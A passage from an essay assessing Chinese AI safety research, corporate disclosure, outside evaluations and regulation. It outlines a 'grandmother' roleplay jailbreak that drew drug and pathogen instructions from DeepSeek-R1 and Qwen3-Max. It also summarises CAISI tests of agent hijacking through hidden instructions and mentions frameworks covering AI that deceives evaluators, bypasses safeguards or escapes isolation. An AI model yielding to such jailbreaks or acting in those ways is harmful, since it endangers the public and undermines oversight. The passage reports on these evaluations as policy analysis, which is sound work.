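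Money helps to explain the pattern. EconoTimes cites a ChinaTalk essay by Nick Corvino, who argues that China has few full-time jobs for safety researchers outside established institutions, and that independent researchers have "basically no money". Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap. A foreign nonprofit has to register an office in China or run temporary projects with a Chinese partner, whose bank account must handle the funds. Chinese charities received 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023, and 14.6 billion of that went to scientific research, but nobody has published how much reached AI safety. A professor with a salary and students needs such donations less than an independent researcher.

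### Concordia's interest in the result

Concordia has reasons to want Chinese safety research to look substantial. It co-wrote the framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory applied, and it calls itself an independent social enterprise that aims to steer AI development and coordinate preparation for catastrophic risks. In October 2026 it sent a delegation to OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to discuss international cooperation, as Maxwell (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*. A month later Concordia and the AI developer Z.ai published Tse, Galeev and colleagues' *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Three of its eight contributors work for Z.ai.

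There are also reasons to trust Concordia's counts. It put its 2024 list of papers in a public database, so sceptics can read the titles and exclude the weak ones. It has also published unwelcome findings. When it raised its standard for key research groups in 2024, the number that qualified fell from 13 to 11, and it reported that work on interpretability was scarce. In its May 2026 newsletter, it reported that the safety of leading models against loss of control was stagnating. A modest bias towards generosity would not change the answer if the argument needs only a rough count of papers.

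### Papers and results

A count of papers doesn't measure their quality. Concordia tried to address this in 2024 by looking at the senior researchers' records. It found that eight of the 11 groups had someone who had been nominated for a best paper award at a leading conference or ranked in the top 2% of their field by citations. Concordia called these measures incomplete and lagging, and they mostly reflect earlier work on other subjects. Judgments of particular papers are better evidence. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, included a ByteDance paper on making models forget harmful material in its list of the best safety papers of 2023, and the Peking University group won its award for work on alignment itself.

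Shanghai AI Laboratory's influence is harder to show. Its head, Zhou Bowen, has chaired the AI safety working group of TC260, China's main body for AI safety standards, since the group was created in March 2026. The position gives him a direct way to influence national standards, and he used the group's first meeting to call for anticipating frontier risks. But the six priorities that TC260 published days later were more ordinary, including agent safety, data protection and services that imitate human companions. None was specifically about biological weapons or loss of control.

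Alex Colville of the China Media Project names Concordia among the well-connected groups that amplify China's regulations and promises, and argues that outsiders should measure all this activity against safety failures they can observe. In Colville's own test, the project asked DeepSeek-R1 to play a grandmother, a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier, and got instructions for making fentanyl and anthrax. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gave more detail. OpenAI closed the project's accounts after a single such prompt.

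Colville also doubts the motives behind the official activity. According to an expert commentary published with a Chinese government safety framework, the framework would help to "gain international trust" and so make it easier for Chinese AI to expand abroad. This is a fair reason to discount official statements, but a weaker reason to discount a published experiment, which other researchers can repeat whatever its sponsors' motives.

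The jailbreaks are a few informal trials on models from 2025, and they test company safeguards, so they don't weaken the refutation of reading A. They do show that a country can produce dozens of safety papers a month while its best-known companies release models that are vulnerable to an old jailbreak technique.

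## What Chinese AI companies test, build and publish

The claim is strongest for companies, which have published little about safety. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, reported on 857 model releases between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese companies (Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai). It found published safety-test results for 31 of the releases, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters story. Only nine releases (1.1%) had a result at or before launch, and 813 had no safety disclosure.

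### What the count measures

SemiAnalysis counted only specific results for an identifiable version of a model, not general promises to take safety seriously. The results could concern harmful answers, privacy, refusals, dangerous abilities or resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Thirteen releases fell into neither group, presumably because they came with some safety material but no result that met the definition.

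According to the Russian news site SecurityLab (2026), results for sixteen models came out only after release, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. Among reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, 93% had no published results. Of the nine disclosures available at launch, four dealt with how the model behaves. Only three documents covered abilities useful for cyberattacks or biological harm.

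The total averages about 95 releases per company, so many must be minor variants, and a count of flagship models alone might show a higher share with published safety results. The period also goes back to 2021, when publishing safety results for each model was much less common in any country.

The count is good evidence for half of reading C, that Chinese companies publish little. It doesn't measure private testing, so it does not establish reading B, that they do no safety work. The other half of reading C compares them with American companies, which requires the same count for those companies. The American rate would probably fall well short of 100%, because American companies release minor variants too.

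SecurityLab wrongly claimed in its headline on these figures that China had thrown out safety rules to beat Silicon Valley. According to the article itself, China has no mandatory check for dangerous abilities in frontier models, so there was no such rule to throw out. The article also notes that missing results don't mean developers skipped internal tests. Thorbecke made a smaller mistake in the companies' favour, writing that 3.6% of releases were "accompanied by" a published safety report, when fewer than a third of those 31 releases had a result by launch day.

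### What the companies have done

Several companies did more in the second half of 2026, in some cases too late for SemiAnalysis to count it.

Z.ai announced its GLM-5.3 model in August but held back the weights for two weeks to finish safety evaluations and strengthen the model's security, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). It had reason to be careful because the model is good at finding software vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests this skill, just above the 83.8% of Anthropic's Mythos 5. It was weaker at turning vulnerabilities into working attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. Z.ai restricted the most sensitive features to vetted security partners and added safeguards against malicious requests.

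Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously cited safety in public as its reason for delaying the release of weights. Concordia later co-wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, so it is not fully independent of the labs. Release timing matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Still, a two-week delay is short, and it is only slight evidence that Chinese companies would slow down for safety.

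Moonshot instead removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October. Thorbecke cites the resulting cut in the model's cyber capabilities as one sign that Chinese companies are getting more serious about safety. This safeguard suits open-weight models, because a user who strips out trained refusals still has to teach the model anything it never learned.

Tencent, too, limited cybersecurity training data for its Hy4 model, according to *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026). When Tencent (2026) announced Hy4 on 4 November, it promised to publish the weights and a system card within days. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Tencent said its approach to responsible release focused on cybersecurity and biological safety. The card was 81 pages long and included frontier-risk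 evaluations by independent third parties, which Thorbecke calls a first for a major Chinese AI company. The data limit is a safeguard, and the card reports actual testing, a kind of disclosure that SemiAnalysis had rarely found.

DeepSeek is harder to judge. Lee's report of its unpublished internal tests is second-hand. Thorbecke reports that the company also commissioned a third party to test whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control, a danger that Chinese labs supposedly ignore. However, Thorbecke does not name the evaluator or give the result. If both reports are right, DeepSeek fits reading C much better than reading B.

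In October ByteDance's Seed AI lab told staff it was setting up a Model-Alignment & Preparedness department, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026), which relies on a Chinese news report of an internal email. Its remit includes alignment training, safety evaluations, keeping AI agents within their authorised limits, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Seed also plans to work more with outside evaluators. The department takes over an existing Responsible AI team, but ByteDance has so far only announced the reorganisation, and it isn't yet clear what research will follow.

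Alibaba added safeguards to its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed. Keeping a model closed limits misuse but also protects revenue, so it is weak evidence that Alibaba is concerned about safety.

Most of this work is testing and safeguards, with little sign of new alignment methods. But measuring serious harm is part of safety research, so the evaluations at Z.ai and Tencent refute the absolute form of reading B. The evidence for a broader change is weaker because it covers only a few months and comes largely from the companies themselves or from a single newspaper column.

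### How outsiders grade them

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) directly compares companies in different countries. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 and had a panel of seven experts grade nine companies. The panel included Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The overall scores run from 0 to 4.3.

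| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

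The three companies with failing overall grades were DeepSeek from China, xAI from the United States and Mistral from Europe. People rarely conclude from Mistral's grade that European labs do no safety research.

However, all three Chinese companies got an F for risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and outside checks on them. According to the evidence given to the panel, all five American companies had published tests of biological or chemical risk for the flagship models under review. DeepSeek and Alibaba had published nothing on the subject for theirs, and neither had Mistral. Z.ai referred to safety evaluations of GLM-5 but gave no details. This comparison is far smaller than the SemiAnalysis count, but it includes both countries, and it supports reading C.

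Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI on current harms, a category that depends heavily on safety benchmarks and recorded incidents. Poor marks for published tests and middling marks for measured behaviour are what one would expect from companies that do some safety work but don't publicise it, though companies that only borrowed other people's methods could get the same marks. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice.

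Its reviewers harshly criticized what they could see of the three Chinese companies' work. None of the three had published a safety framework, a document explaining which risks would make a developer add protections or stop. The reviewers said that leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance amounted to "complete passivity". But they credited Z.ai with some proactive safety research built into its products and noted that Alibaba has safety staff in both its Qwen model team and its security team.

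The three companies also got a little credit for signing industry safety pledges, although one reviewer called the pledges generic. Signing a pledge doesn't show that a company will act on it, and this applies to American companies too. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous.

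The index leaves out Tencent, Moonshot and ByteDance, and its evidence ends before Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3, so it can't show whether the recent activity would have raised any company's grade.

### Weak safeguards and missing research

Outsiders can also test the models themselves. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) does this for the predecessor of GLM-5.3. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government body that evaluates AI models. It found GLM-5.2 to be probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release in June, with mixed safeguards:

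- **Cyberattacks.** GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved developing an attack step by step without an openly malicious purpose.
- **Biology.** It answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones.
- **Hijacking.** Attackers can hide instructions in an email or document to take control of an AI agent. None of the 31 public attacks that CAISI drew on worked against GLM-5.2. Under attacks tailored to each model, it held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones.

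The comparison with American models is not quite like for like. CAISI tested the closed American models with their extra filters switched on, but it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any extra filters that Z.ai may use on its service. The comparison is a fair measure of what a user can get from each model, since anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it without filters, but a less fair measure of how hard each company tried.

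Z.ai had published no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on safeguards, cyberattack ability or hijacking, but an outside test found some working protections. This is a good reason not to treat a lack of published results as proof that a developer did no safety work.

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers more companies in less depth. It tracks cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks in models from 15 developers worldwide. Its first report, on the third quarter of 2025, found that trends differed among Chinese companies. The measured risk from DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose and then fell for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, while the biological risk from Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply. Loss-of-control risk rose sharply for Grok, from the American company xAI. On a test with 31 kinds of jailbreak, only 40% of models scored above 80, and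 only the Claude and GPT families did so consistently. These results are a year old, but they suggest that weak safeguards were then common both in China and elsewhere, except at the two American companies that make Claude and GPT.

The quality of a model's safeguards depends on more than research. A company can study a danger and fail to solve it, release a model before the fix is ready, or decide that too many refusals will drive users away. GLM-5.2's advantage over other Chinese models suggests that somebody at Z.ai put effort into protecting it, but doesn't show whether they discovered anything new. Weak safeguards are better evidence that a developer is careless than that it does no safety research, and the "but China" argument requires only the milder claim of carelessness.

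### What Chinese rules require

Reading D, that Chinese companies mean political content control when they talk about safety, fits Chinese law better than it fits what the companies have recently done. National rules require providers of public AI services to register their algorithms, pass a security assessment before launch, label AI-generated content and record where their training data came from. According to the Future of Life Institute, violations can bring fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, and regulators can suspend a service. A national standard explains how to carry out the assessment. It is officially voluntary, but companies treat it as nearly compulsory because regulators use it to judge compliance. The content tests put political security first, and Sacks reported that officials review products mainly for compliance with censorship.

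As of June 2026, the institute found no binding national rule that explicitly addressed frontier risks, and no finished voluntary standard for them. A draft standard from Shanghai lists biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication among the dangers of large models, but its section on testing dangerous abilities covers only cyberattacks. A Chinese company therefore breaks no national rule if it releases a model without checking whether it helps with pathogens, though it could lose the service if its chatbot is politically embarrassing.

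Legal requirements also explain some of the difference in what American and Chinese companies publish. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, though not all of these laws are in force yet. American companies were already publishing such results before these laws, but they will soon have less choice about it than their Chinese competitors.

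Chinese authorities recommend more than they require. In September 2026 TC260, the standards committee, published version 3.0 of its voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework covers loss of control and, according to SecurityLab, mentions AI systems that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators, bypass safeguards or escape from isolated environments. It sets no mandatory thresholds for the most powerful models. Version 2.0 already included a recommendation that developers test regularly for loss of control, although Thorbecke describes the topic as an addition to the framework. If Chinese companies ran such tests, they rarely published the results.

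Companies can also volunteer their models for testing by CAICT, the government think tank. In July 2025 it released results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, rating two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter. CAICT keeps most of its detailed results anonymous, so the public often can't tell which company has a problem.

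Content control and other kinds of safety overlap in these tests. CAICT and the Chinese company Ant Group found that 6% of the reasoning by DeepSeek's R1 model touched on sensitive categories, which they called a new type of content security risk. CAICT also tested AI coding models for security problems unrelated to politics. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities began work on another safety benchmark in July 2026, and that their concerns included data leaks and false answers. Much official safety work in China is ordinary quality control rather than censorship or research on catastrophic risks.

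Reading D is a claim about proportions, and nobody has published how Chinese companies divide their safety budgets. The law gives them strong reasons to spend heavily on controlling political content. But Z.ai, Moonshot and Tencent took measures in 2026 to limit their models' help with cyberattacks even though China had no binding national rule on frontier risks.
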